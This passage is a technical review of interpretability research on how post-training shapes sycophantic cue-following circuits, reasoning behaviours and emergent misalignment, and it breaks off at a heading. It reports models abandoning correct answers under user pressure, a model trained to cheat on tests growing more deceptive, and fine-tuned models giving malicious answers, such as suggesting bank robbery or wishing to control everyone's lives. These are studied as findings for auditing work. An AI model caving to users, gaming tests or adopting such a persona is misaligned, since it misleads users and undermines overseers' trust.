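*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta et al., October 2026) follows a circuit through several stages of post-training. It concerns cues, which are pieces of text in the prompt that point to one answer without giving real evidence for it. The four main types are a stated opinion, such as "I think the answer is B"; an earlier answer that the prompt falsely presents as the model's own; an irrelevant fact about one of the wrong options; and an example that shows the same question with a wrong answer.

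Caving means answering a multiple-choice question correctly without the cue and choosing the cued wrong option with it. The caving rate is the share of such switches among the questions that the model answers correctly without the cue. Susceptibility also counts smaller shifts:

susceptibility = p(cued option, with cue) − p(cued option, without cue)

If a cue raises the probability of option B from 0.10 to 0.45 and the correct option stays ahead at 0.50, the susceptibility is 0.35 but the model has not caved. Across chat models and types of cue, caving rates ranged from 4% to 98%.

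Gupta and colleagues looked for the heads responsible by patching within a single model. On a prompt with a cue, they replaced a head's output at the last token with its output on the same prompt without the cue, and checked whether the correct answer returned. They ranked the heads this way and then patched the top eight together on other questions. This reversed 92% of the switches in Llama 3.1 8B, 85% in Qwen2.5 7B and 69% in Gemma 2 9B, over all four types of cue. Random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. (In Llama, a fifth of the test cases had also helped to select the heads, so its figure may be slightly too high.)

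The types of cue share these heads. When the researchers selected heads without using one type of cue, those heads still reversed 60% to 98% of the switches that type caused in the two models they tested. The circuit is less compact in Qwen2.5 14B, where eight heads reversed only 44%.

Gupta and colleagues call a head a reader if, from the last token, it most often attends most strongly to the letter of the cued option. They call a head a writer if patching it reverses many switches but it usually attends mostly to something else. These labels are rough. Readers also attend to a letter because the model is about to choose it, even without a cue. In Gemma 2 2B, the only model in which they tested the path from readers to writers, the writers also passed on the effect of three random nearby heads.

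*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly what one such head does in Llama 3, the predecessor of Llama 3.1. The researchers placed a misleading passage before a factual question. Restoring the whole output of head 24 in layer 17 to its value without the passage raised the probability of the correct answer by 47 percentage points. Restoring only where the head attended, without changing the information it read, raised it by 42 points. This is a routing mechanism in which the head copies whichever option it attends to, and earlier heads determine which one by changing a feature at the option tokens. The head with the same number is the main writer in Llama 3.1 8B.

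### Why copying the heads' weights changed little

If post-training had built cue-following into these heads, giving a chat model the base model's version of them should reduce its caving. Gupta and colleagues copied the base model's query and output weights for three readers and three writers into the chat model. A head's query weights help determine where it attends, and its output weights determine what it adds to the residual stream. In the SFT checkpoint of Tulu 3 8B, an openly documented chat model built on the Llama 3.1 8B base, the caving rate was 80% before the copy and 81% to 82% after. In Gemma 2 2B, the rate fell from 100% to 95% to 99%, on questions chosen because the model caved on them.

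This shows that the weights they copied do not account for the difference in caving. It does not show that the heads behave the same way in both models, because a copied head still receives its input from the other layers of the chat model. Suppose a head's attention score for the cued letter is *w*·*h*, where *w* stands for its query weights and *h* for its input. Let *w* be 1.00 in the base model and 1.02 in the chat model, and let *h* be 0.5 and 3.0:

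base model: 1.00 × 0.5 = 0.50

chat model: 1.02 × 3.0 = 3.06

chat model with base weights: 1.00 × 3.0 = 3.00

The head is six times as responsive in the chat model, but copying its weights undoes only about 2% of the change.

A positive control suggests that something like this happened in Tulu. Gupta and colleagues copied layers 0 to 11 of the SFT checkpoint into the base model, and caving in chat format rose from 21% to 90%. All six of the heads are in layer 15 or later, so none of them had changed. Copying only the MLPs of the first two layers raised caving to 57%. (These copies also made the base model much better at answering in chat format, so they did more than change its response to cues.)

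Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same separation between where a change is written in the weights and where it becomes important. In *Weight Patching*, they compared base models with versions that follow instructions. Patching activations pointed to attention heads in the middle layers, while copying weights pointed mainly to neurons in early layers. On a task that required answers in capital letters, disabling the middle heads badly damaged performance, but restoring those heads alone in the base model recovered little of it.

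*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) used model stitching, which joins the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another, to study models judging whether a German text was written by a human or an AI. Probes on the activations could tell the two kinds of text apart, but the models used this information poorly in their answers, and post-training made the answers worse on average. In the two models with checkpoints from every stage, the change happened during SFT and came from weights in the early layers, but from the middle layers on, its effects were in the activations at the question and the answer prompt, which came after the text. Post-training had mostly changed how the models turned a judgment they already represented into an answer.

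### How the prompt format misleads

An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), concluded instead that post-training largely shapes the tendency to cave. It gave base and chat models identical prompts, which seems the fairest way to compare them. The Llama 3.1 8B base model switched to the cued answer 11 times, and the chat model did so about 5,950 times. In OLMo 2 7B, an open model with public checkpoints from each training stage, the rate rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after SFT.

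A probe on the base models' activations was trained to predict which prompts would make the chat model cave. In four of five model families, it did only slightly better on prompts with cues than on the same questions without them. The directions it found were also almost unrelated to those in the chat models, with cosine similarities of 0.04 to 0.10. An auditor would reasonably have concluded that the chat models' directions were nearly new.

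Base models have had little or no training on chat templates. In the October paper, Gupta and colleagues report that four of six base models answered only 11% to 16% of questions correctly in chat format, even without a cue. A model that rarely gives the right answer has few chances to abandon it. They therefore repeated the comparison in plain text, which both kinds of model can handle, using only questions that both answered correctly without the cue.

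| Model family | Chat format: base | Chat format: chat model | Plain text: base | Plain text: chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0% | 62% | 70% | 62% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2% | 37% | 71% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 48% | 75% | 58% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 19% | 77% | 33% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46% | 14% | 51% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 20% | 15% | 25% | 8% |

In chat format, post-training seems to add caving in the first four families. In plain text, caving falls clearly in Gemma 2 9B and Llama, and the small fall in Gemma 2 2B could be chance. Only OLMo still shows an increase, which is no longer statistically significant when the researchers measure caving from the text the models write instead of the scores of the answer letters. The chat-format figures for these families are also based on only 31 to 51 questions each.

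The increase in chat format still matters, because people use that format and would see much more caving from the Llama chat model than from the base model. But post-training did not have to create the tendency, because the base model already caved on three-quarters of the plain-text questions. The biggest change was in the condition under which the tendency appears, which is gating. Someone who compares the models using only the chat template will find the mechanism off in one and on in the other, and can easily conclude that only one of them has it.

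### Two hundred ordinary examples

The next experiment tested how much training it takes to switch the circuit on in chat format. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model for 50 steps on 200 ordinary assistant examples without cues. On a fixed set of prompts with cues, the base model chose the cued option about 22% of the time before training and 86% to 94% of the time afterward, depending on which examples they drew. Tulu's full SFT model, trained on 939,000 examples, chose it 80% of the time.

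The new caving depended largely on the eight heads that the researchers had already found in Meta's own Llama chat model. Patching those heads reversed 54% to 73% of the switches, while patching random heads reversed at most 3%. Training on even 200 examples of computer code raised caving to 81% or more, though the eight heads then accounted for less of it. Without a cue, the briefly trained models answered only about half of the questions correctly, compared with 73% for the full SFT model, so they were not equivalent to it.

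Some of the effect appears in the base model without further training. When the researchers put eight ordinary dialogue turns before the question, the base model began to yield to the user's wrong answer in chat format. They then rewrote the same eight exchanges as plain questions and answers, without the user and assistant markers. On 41 prompts that the model answered correctly in both versions, it yielded on 19 with the markers and on none without them. These prompts came from only 11 different questions, so the exact rate is uncertain.

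Gupta and colleagues also steered the base model with a single vector, the average difference between the SFT and base models' activations at the last token of prompts without cues. Adding this vector at layer 12 raised the base model's rate of cued answers to 87%, compared with 78% for the SFT model and about 18% for the base model with a random vector added. Subtracting the two models' activations therefore detects the change. Interpreting the difference is harder, because the vector comes from prompts without cues and nothing marks it as related to sycophancy. It may mostly represent being an assistant in a conversation.

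In this experiment, an auditor who searched the 200 training examples for the cause of sycophancy would have found no user suggesting a wrong answer and no assistant accepting one. The common explanation, that human raters prefer agreement and training on their preferences teaches models to agree, may well contribute to sycophancy in many systems.

### Exchanging attention between the DPO and RL checkpoints

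Later stages of post-training can change how strongly a model uses a circuit that is already active. Tulu 3 and OLMo 2 both go through SFT, then DPO, then RL that rewards answers a program can check. Gupta and colleagues compared the DPO checkpoints with the RL checkpoints trained from them in 13 tests. Susceptibility rose in 12, and the rise was statistically significant in 11. The increases were modest, ranging from about 0.01 to 0.12.

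To find out whether attention was responsible, they exchanged attention patterns between the two checkpoints. An attention pattern is the full set of shares that a head gives to each token. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the same prompt through the DPO and RL checkpoints and record every attention pattern.
2. Choose the six layers just below the lowest reader head, which are layers 10 to 15 in Tulu 3 8B and 12 to 17 in OLMo 2 7B.
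3. Run the DPO checkpoint again, but make every head in those six layers use the RL checkpoint's attention pattern. The DPO checkpoint still uses its own weights for everything else.
4. Measure its susceptibility, then repeat the exchange in the other direction.

The result is the fraction *M* of the difference that the exchange moves:

M = [ S(DPO with RL attention) − S(DPO) ] / [ S(RL) − S(DPO) ]

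Suppose susceptibility is 0.40 after DPO and 0.46 after RL. If *M* is 0.7, putting the RL checkpoint's attention into the DPO checkpoint raises susceptibility to 0.442, and putting the DPO checkpoint's attention into the RL checkpoint lowers it to 0.418.

On held-out questions with suggested answers, *M* was at least 0.72 in Tulu and at least 0.61 in OLMo, and the two directions of the exchange differed by only 0.01. The models still answered correctly when there was no cue. Most of the increase from RL is therefore mediated by where heads in these layers attend.

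The location fits separate evidence from *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026), which studied Meta's Llama 3.1 8B chat model. That model shares its base model with Tulu. Restoring the last token's activations one layer at a time showed that the user's opinion begins to affect that token at about layer 12, while the answer becomes settled only from layer 17. Disabling a small set of the earlier heads removed most of the yielding and barely changed accuracy when there was no cue.

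The exchange can detect changes that the weight copy missed, because an attention pattern depends on a head's inputs as well as its weights. If training changes an early layer so that a later head attends more to the cue, copying the later head's weights leaves the effect in place, but copying its attention pattern transfers it. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, however, because the weight copies compared base models with SFT or chat models at six selected heads, while the exchange compared DPO with RL across all heads in six other layers. The exchange also doesn't identify which weights RL changed.

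Looking for the heads whose attention changed most visibly would have worked less well. The readers attended to the cued letter 5 to 6 percentage points more often after RL than after DPO. But when the researchers adjusted only this attention, susceptibility moved a little over a third of the way towards the other checkpoint's level in OLMo and not at all in Tulu. As with the gate heads in refusal, the most noticeable change can result from a change earlier in the circuit.

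Gupta and colleagues also swapped the components of attention separately. Swapping the queries, which help determine which earlier tokens a token attends to, transferred about half of the difference in both models. In Tulu, adding one fixed vector to the last token's queries in each of the six layers worked as well as swapping the queries. This resembles the constant offset with which DPO made GPT-2 less toxic, and a dictionary could miss it for the same reason. In OLMo, the fixed vector reproduced less than half of the effect, so the change there depends more on the prompt.

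### Controls, missed predictions and the 70B model

Exchanging attention might change a model's behaviour just by disturbing it, so the researchers repeated the exchange in other layers as a control. They had decided in advance that the six middle layers should move more than twice as much of the difference as any control set. Tulu failed this test because two random sets of layers moved 63% to 74% of the difference, about as much as the middle layers did.

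Both sets happened to include layer 17, which contains the main writer. A second round of controls left out the middle layers and the layers with readers or the writer. In 80 results from random sets, the difference never moved by as much as 30% in either direction. Layer 17 alone moved it by 64% to 68%. The revised account, in which the change acts through the middle layers and the main writer's layer, is plausible, but the researchers noticed the role of layer 17 on the same questions they used to test it.

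The researchers list all 13 of the rules they set in advance that were not met. For example, they expected that exchanging the values (the information a head passes on once it attends to a token) would have almost no effect, but in Tulu it moved 33% to 38% of the difference. Post-training had therefore changed some of what these heads pass on as well as where they attend. The dates of the rules come from the researchers' own log, which has no outside timestamp. The attention exchange also covers only one pair of checkpoints per pipeline, with 57 questions for Tulu and 54 for OLMo. It also had an effect with two other types of cue, moving 48% to 78% of the difference in the three cases where the difference was clear.

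Susceptibility rose in every test except the one on Tulu 3 70B, where it changed by −0.001. The released RL update at 70B changed the model's weights 45 times less, relative to their size, than the update at 8B. There was hardly any training for the test to detect, so the result is weak evidence that larger models resist the effect.

RL does not always leave a model more susceptible. Meta's chat model, which has the same base as Tulu 3 8B, was less susceptible than Tulu's final checkpoint by 0.15 to 0.16. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) describes a larger drop, of about tenfold, in sycophantic behaviour from Llama 3.1 70B to Llama 3.3 70B. The heads behind the behaviour were still there, and removing their contribution had a greater effect in the newer model. An auditor who checked only whether the circuit existed would have missed this improvement, and would miss an increase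 too.

### Free-form answers and plain doubt

The circuit matters much less when models answer in their own words. Gupta and colleagues used open trivia questions in which the user states a wrong belief. Gemma 2 2B gave up 154 of its 218 correct answers, and patching the circuit restored 16% of them, compared with 1% to 7% for random heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, patching the circuit restored 4 of 56 answers, one more than the best random set of heads, while patching the writers alone restored 10.

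Chen and colleagues found that in the same Llama model, 8 of the 10 early heads that mattered most for multiple-choice questions were also among the top 10 for free-form trivia. This seems to conflict with the October paper's result, but the two measure different things. The overlap shows that the heads rank similarly for both kinds of question, not how much of the caving they explain. Chen and colleagues also looked only at the earlier heads that carry the user's opinion. The circuit in the October paper includes later heads that attend to answer letters, which free-form questions don't have. The early part of the mechanism may well be general and the later part specific to multiple choice.

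Users can also push back without naming an answer, for example by asking "Are you sure?" Chen and colleagues found that only 4 of the top 10 heads were the same as when users named one. Several of the others represented the model's original correct answer and seemed to suppress it. In the October paper's version of this test, patching the circuit reversed 75% of the retractions in Gemma 2 2B and 44% in Llama. The researchers had set a threshold of 50%. An auditor who measured only the response to stated opinions could therefore miss a change in how a model responds to doubt alone.

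The circuit also responds to correct cues. Gupta and colleagues reduced Gemma 2 2B's attention to the cue to a tenth of its normal weight, which removed 75% of the caving that the cue had added. When the cue pointed to the correct answer, the same change removed 76% of the accuracy that the cue had added. Post-training seems to have strengthened a general use of hints in the prompt, so an auditor who searches for a feature specific to sycophancy may not find one.

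## Reasoning models: learning when to use what the base model can do

RL made Tulu and OLMo follow cues slightly more, largely by changing where existing heads attend. Reasoning models are a harder test of how far such changes can go, because they behave much less like their base models. Before answering, a reasoning model writes a long chain of thought in which it checks results and sometimes switches approaches. Developers make these models mainly through RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which Tulu and OLMo also went through, or through distillation, in which a model learns by SFT to imitate a stronger reasoning model's chains of thought.

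Some of the resulting dispositions are easy to measure. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports self-correction in roughly 21% to 55% of reasoning models' responses and 3% to 15% of comparable chat models' responses, while planning was about equally common in both. Self-correction was several times more frequent in the reasoning models, but the chat models already did it occasionally.

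### A direction that only the reasoning model acts on

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking, in which a model drops one line of reasoning and tries another, often after writing "Wait". They compared Llama 3.1 8B with a reasoning model that DeepSeek had distilled from it. The reasoning model solved 300 problems, and GPT-4o marked the sentences where it backtracked. Both models then read these solutions while the researchers recorded their activations at layer 10, between 8 and 13 tokens before each backtrack. That is usually near the start of the previous sentence. From each model they computed a direction:

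v = mean activation before backtracking − mean activation at comparable positions overall

The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Adding the base model's direction to the reasoning model's activations made the reasoning model backtrack much more, about as much as adding its own direction did. Neither direction made the base model backtrack.

Random noise also made the reasoning model write "Wait" more often, but the base model's direction had a much larger effect. When Ward and colleagues projected this direction onto the model's output vocabulary, it did not favour "wait" or "but", so it was not simply making the word more likely directly. Directions from later layers did favour such words but were worse at causing backtracking. The layer 10 direction therefore seems to represent something more abstract, although nobody has established what.

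The direction is also only part of the mechanism. It is present in much of the text, including many places where no backtracking follows, and absent before some backtracks. Ward and colleagues suspect that it is one of several signals the reasoning model combines. They studied a single pair of models and measured backtracking by counting "wait" and "hmm", though they confirmed by reading that about 83% of the sentences this method flagged were backtracking.

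### Why a search for new directions would miss it

If the direction is about equally active in both models, a crosscoder at layer 10 would give it a shared latent, and a diff-SAE would have almost no difference to represent. The models differ in how strongly their later layers read it, as in the scaling example from the first section, except that here the strength rose from roughly zero.

This makes backtracking a borderline case of reweighting. The base model has the feature, but it may lack the later mechanism that turns the feature into backtracking. An auditor could detect the change by adding the same direction to both models and comparing how they respond. But the auditor first needs a candidate direction, and Ward and colleagues found theirs by starting from examples of the behaviour.

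Baek and Tegmark (2025) drew the opposite conclusion from similar evidence. In *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, they trained crosscoders on Qwen models and their distilled versions and described self-reflection as a feature unique to the distilled models. Some of the latents most specific to the base model were also active in reasoning text, but steering with them did not make the base model correct itself more. Baek and Tegmark concluded that these latents represented only the word "wait".

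They also removed latents with larger decoder norms in the distilled model. This made words such as "Wait" much less likely in the distilled model but changed little in the base model. Removing such a latent takes a longer vector away from the distilled model than from the base, however, so some of this contrast follows from how they chose the latents. Both studies found that the base model represents something related to backtracking without acting on it, but they differ on whether to call it the same feature.

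Researchers who start from the behaviour don't have to settle that question first. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, trained a crosscoder on the same Llama pair as Ward and colleagues. They estimated how much each of its 32,768 latents raised or lowered the probability of "wait", then examined the 50 strongest in each direction. The two models shared many of these latents, so a search restricted to new latents would have excluded them. Strengthening one of the latents that suppressed "wait" made the model return to its initial approach, and strengthening another made it express uncertainty.

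### Constructive model diffing

Crosscoders assume that the differences between two models are linear features. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, instead tried to rebuild a reasoning model's performance from the base model and a few added parts. If a small intervention is enough, the base model must already be able to do most of the work. In the version published at the ICML conference in 2026, this constructive model diffing has five steps:

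1. Collect the reasoning model's chains of thought, average its activations over each sentence, and train a very small SAE on the averages. Its 5 to 50 latents sort sentences into categories, such as "problem decomposition" or "performing calculations".
2. Have the base model read chains of thought for 9,794 other questions. Mark the tokens where its top prediction differs from what the reasoning model wrote, and use the SAE to give each of these tokens a category.
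3. Train one steering vector per category, with a small network that sets its strength, so that the base model predicts the reasoning model's token. The base model's own weights stay fixed.
4. Let the base model answer new questions while the reasoning model follows along. Where the two disagree about the next token, the SAE reads the reasoning model's activations, chooses a category, and the base model receives that category's vector.
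5. Calculate how much of the performance gap the resulting hybrid recovers:

gap recovered = (hybrid accuracy − base accuracy) / (reasoning model accuracy − base accuracy)

The small SAE is more reliable than the large ones discussed earlier. When the researchers trained a 15-latent SAE five times from different starting values, an average of 93% of the latents matched between runs.

In one example, the hybrid had to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| for a quadratic that stays between −1 and 1. It first arrived at 1, wrote that this seemed too low, tried specific values and reached the correct answer, 17. The base model alone got the problem wrong. The researchers steered about 12% of the hybrid's tokens.

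### Nine pairs of models

Venhoff and colleagues tested nine pairs on mathematics problems, including GSM8K (grade-school problems) and MATH500 (competition problems). The Open-Reasoner-Zero models were trained by RL directly from Qwen base models. The distilled models were trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, and QwQ-32B was trained with both SFT and RL.

| Training | Reasoning models | Gap recovered | Tokens steered |
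|---|---|---|---|
| RL | Open-Reasoner-Zero 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B and 32B | About 76% | 5–12% |
| SFT distillation | R1 distillations of Qwen 1.5B, 14B and 32B, and of Llama 8B | About 11% | 12–24% |
| SFT and RL | QwQ-32B | About 20% | 22–29% |

The researchers conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use skills it acquired in pretraining. Too little steering can't explain the low recovery for distilled models, since those hybrids had more of their tokens steered than the RL ones. But the 76% figure doesn't directly measure how much reasoning the base model could already do, for three reasons.

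The first is that the hybrid keeps getting help from the trained model. In a 500-token answer with 60 steered tokens and 15 categories, the choice of tokens and categories could carry up to about 500 bits of information, while a three-digit answer needs only about 10. Nothing suggests that the steering encodes answers this way. However, when Venhoff and colleagues argued in the paper's first version that 15 vectors hold too little information to supply the right words for hundreds of problems, they did not account for how often the reasoning model chooses among those vectors.

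A more direct test in that version suggests that timing matters, but less than the title implies. The test compared several hybrids of Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B on MATH500. The hybrids also used a general vector, trained on reasoning text as a whole to capture common traits such as writing in the first person.

| Model | Accuracy | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.4% | 0% |
| With the general vector only | 76.8% | 58% |
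| With the general vector and random vectors | 77.2% | 60% |
| With the general vector and trained vectors, categories chosen at random | 77.8% | 63% |
| Full hybrid | 84.4% | 91% |
| QwQ-32B | 86.4% | 100% |

Choosing the right category accounted for 6.6 of the 21 points gained. Most of the rest came from the general vector, a constant offset of the kind a dictionary can miss.

The second reason is that the vectors are trained, and training can produce a shortcut. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) used RL to train one steering vector per layer in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 14.3% to 42.9%, close to the 43.8% from training the whole model. A single vector at the last layer raised accuracy to 29.4%, mainly by making answers start with "To". Adding that word to the prompt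 gave about three-quarters of this vector's gain. The base model could evidently solve many more problems than it usually did, but changing the opening word is hardly a reasoning mechanism. The effect was weaker in Llama, where the favoured word was "Step".

The third reason is that the models were prompted differently. In the published version, the base and hybrid models received only a plain question, while every reasoning model was also told to reason step by step and mark its final answer. The prompt can't explain the hybrid's improvement over the base model, since both received the same one. But the gap between the base and reasoning models includes whatever the base model would have gained from the extra instructions, so a better prompt alone might have recovered some of the performance that the hybrid did.

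### Why distilled models are harder to rebuild

The backtracking result suggests one explanation for the 11%. A vector can trigger a mechanism in the base model only if the later layers already respond to it. In the distilled Llama, distillation had trained those layers to turn an old feature into backtracking, and adding the same feature to the base model did not produce backtracking. A hybrid built on that base model would fail in the same way. Recovery can therefore be low even if the distilled model reuses old features extensively, as long as distillation changed what the later layers do with them.

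The construction may also have been too weak. In the first version of the paper, the hybrid for the distilled Qwen 32B recovered 57% of the gap on MATH500 and 82% on GSM8K. That version gave the base model a chain-of-thought prompt. It also tried several steering strengths at each token and kept the result to which the reasoning model assigned the highest probability, which gave the reasoning model more influence. The large difference between the versions shows that recovery depends on the method as well as on the two models.

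Details of the published method support the same conclusion. For the distilled Qwen 14B on MATH500, 82% of the steered tokens fell into one category, "problem restatement", and 17% into another, so two vectors did almost all the steering. The training examples also stopped after 2,048 tokens. If the distilled models' chains of thought were often longer, the vectors would have been trained mostly on their opening passages, where restating the problem is common.

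Distillation can also succeed with a very small change to the weights. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a chat model, on 1,000 of DeepSeek-R1's solutions. They froze the original weights and added an adapter to each weight matrix that reads one direction and writes another. The adapters had less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model, but they recovered 73% to 90% of the improvement from full fine-tuning on three benchmarks. Each of the 448 adapters can respond to its own input, so together they're much more flexible than a handful of vectors at one layer. This result doesn't rule out new mechanisms, but it shows that low recovery in a hybrid doesn't necessarily mean distillation changed a large part of the model.

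### SFT and RL under other methods

Other comparisons also show larger changes after SFT than after RL. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* compares SFT and RL models trained from the same base models on the same data. Crosscoders showed many latents whose decoder norm was more than four times as large in the SFT model as in the base model, but few such latents after RL. The top 50 SFT latents stayed much the same through training, while the top RL latents kept changing.

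These crosscoders used an L1 penalty, which can make amplified features look new. The comparison is therefore some evidence that SFT changed more features, but weaker evidence that it created more. Both crosscoders had this flaw, but it could have caused more existing features to be counted as new after SFT if SFT amplified more of them.

The researchers then looked for shared features behind the RL model's improvement on tasks it hadn't been trained on. In Qwen3-4B they found 50 latents that were more active in the RL model across all five test tasks. When they set these latents to a high value in the base model, it correctly answered 21% to 38% of the questions that only the RL model had got right. This fits amplification, but the tests were multiple-choice, and on a four-option question a model that dropped its wrong answer and chose randomly among the other three would be right a third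 of the time.

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, found a similar contrast in attention heads. SFT and distillation brought many heads into the circuit for mathematical reasoning, and most of those from SFT stayed. RL brought in fewer, and many dropped out as training continued. These heads existed before post-training, although Park and colleagues call them "emergent". They had not been important enough to enter the base model's circuit.

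Their tests of what the new heads do gave mixed results. Disabling the heads in a distilled 1.5B model lowered its score on a 30-problem mathematics contest from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem. Disabling them in the 7B model raised its score. The contrast also appears in chains of thought. *ReJump* (2025) reports that distilled models' reasoning was usually structured more like the teacher's than the base model's.

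### Whether RL also creates

RL may create some features too. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a group of features that RLVR appears to create, alongside others that it only amplifies. One of the new features is active on the phrase that introduces a final answer, and another on "we can write". Pretraining data almost certainly contains such phrases, so these may be old features that were too weak or rare for the dictionary to detect.

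Performance data are hard to interpret for a similar reason. In 2025, Yue and colleagues argued that RLVR adds no new reasoning ability, because base models catch up with RL-trained ones when allowed many attempts per problem. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) answers that RL does create new capacity, citing as proof some problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts but that became solvable during RL.

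However, a base model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. If RL raised its success rate to 5%, it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 256 attempts. RL would seem to have made an impossible problem solvable, although it had only made a rare success 50 times more common. To distinguish a new ability from an amplified one, researchers would need many more attempts from the base model, or evidence from inside it. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) offers some internal evidence for amplification. It concludes that RLVR improved arithmetic by changing the final output distribution, without reshaping how the model represents its reasoning errors.

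The training method therefore gives an auditor a useful first clue. After RL, the auditor can start with the tokens where the base and trained models disagree, since steering at a small share of tokens reproduced most of the improvement in the Open-Reasoner-Zero models. After distillation from another model, the auditor should also look for new features and for old features that later layers use in new ways. But SFT doesn't always create much. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, brief training switched on cue-following. The behavior the model was trained to imitate, and how far it was from what the base model already did, may matter as much as the choice between SFT and RL.

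## Misaligned personas: finding an existing feature that grew

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer 6,000 coding requests with insecure code, and it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. When narrow training on bad examples makes a model's behaviour worse in general, it is called emergent misalignment.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), from OpenAI, reported the same effect with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When a user needed money quickly, a GPT-4o model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank. RL that rewarded wrong answers also caused emergent misalignment in a reasoning model. A reward carries much less information than a set of example answers, so the team suspected that training was drawing on something the model already represented. They therefore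 looked for existing features that had grown.

### Ranking latents by how much they rose

They trained an SAE on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, using 136 billion tokens of pretraining text. It had 2.1 million latents, 64 of them active on each token. They then kept this SAE fixed and used it to compare the GPT-4o chat model before and after harmful fine-tuning:

1. Run both models on 44 questions that tend to bring out misaligned answers. Average each latent's activation over all tokens outside the system message, and subtract the average before fine-tuning from the average after it.
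2. Rank the latents by this increase and keep the top 1,000. Wang and colleagues averaged the increases over nine models, each fine-tuned on a different set of bad answers, and numbered each latent by its rank.
3. Steer the original model with each of the 1,000 latents at one fixed strength. Take the 40 that cause the most misalignment and find the highest strength for each that leaves no more than 10% of answers incoherent. Also check whether subtracting the latent makes the misaligned models behave better.
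4. Read the texts on which the remaining latents are most active.

Ten latents stood out in the steering tests. They ranked between 10th and 573rd by increase in activation, and six ranked below 200th. An auditor who read only the top 20 would have found one of the ten.

### The toxic persona latent

That one was latent 10, which also had the strongest effect on misalignment. In pretraining text, it is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. In chats, it is most active on jailbreaks (prompts meant to make a model ignore its rules), especially those that tell the model to play a character without rules. Its peak activation scored 0.96 at separating these persona jailbreaks from harmless prompts and 0.93 at separating them from other jailbreaks, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" latent.

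Adding this latent's direction to the original GPT-4o made it answer like a comically evil character. When a user offered to grant it one wish, it asked for unlimited control over everyone's lives. Subtracting the direction from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. The increase in the latent's activation also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones across the sets of code and advice that Wang and colleagues compared.

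Wang and colleagues also steered the original model with the latent and measured how well the model predicted the fine-tuning answers. Steering lowered the prediction loss on every set of bad advice and raised it on almost every set of good advice. Fine-tuning on bad advice could therefore reduce the loss just by making an existing feature more active, which would also lead to malicious answers elsewhere because the same feature affects them.

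The latent also became more active before the misaligned behaviour was visible. Mixing 5% bad answers into the training data increased its activation substantially, while the misalignment score stayed at 0%. Mild misalignment appeared only at 25% bad answers for health advice and 75% for code. Similarly, a GPT-4o model trained to cheat on programming tests scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but the latent was more active and the model was more deceptive on other tests.

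However, watching this one latent would not catch every amplified disposition. OpenAI also had a version of GPT-4o without safety training, which gave misaligned answers to 7% of the questions. Fine-tuning it on harmless human-written data as much as tripled that rate, mostly through more of the same kinds of answers. This is a clear case of amplification, yet the toxic persona latent rose little.

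Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they had an easy case. They already knew what behaviour to look for, had 44 questions that elicited it, and compared models before and after a short, narrow round of training. To see how much the questions had helped, they repeated the ranking using examples from the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona latent ranked 58th, and three latents related to sarcasm ranked 45th, 47th and 73rd. Two of the ten important latents fell out of the top 1,000. An auditor could still have found the main ones by reading about 100 descriptions, but would have needed to know which behaviour to measure in the steering step.

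### Why a fixed dictionary registers growth

A crosscoder learns its dictionary from both models, so it can assign a separate latent to a concept that only grew, making the concept look new. With a fixed SAE, the latent exists before the comparison begins. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), which used a fixed SAE on a small Gemma 3 chat model, explains that any change in the latents must come from the model, because the SAE has not adapted.

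The comparison also measures how much each latent's average activation changes. A latent whose average rises from 0.02 to 0.06 scores +0.04 and enters the ranking, with no cut-off that labels it "shared" and removes it. This works for both scaling and gating, since either one raises a latent's average.

Ranking by the size of the increase favours latents that were already very active, though. A latent that goes from 1.00 to 1.10 ranks above one that goes from 0.01 to 0.05, even though the second has grown fivefold. Features for punctuation and formatting are active all the time, so small relative changes can put them near the top. Ranking by ratio would have the opposite problem, since a latent that rose from almost nothing to very little would come first.

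A fixed dictionary is also poorly suited to finding features that training created, because old latents can partly represent a new feature, as in the feature drift experiments. The increase in latent 10 shows that the fine-tuned models contain more of that direction. The ranking alone could not establish that this is the old feature, but the steering results and the loss test make it likely.

### The same approach on Gemma 2 2B

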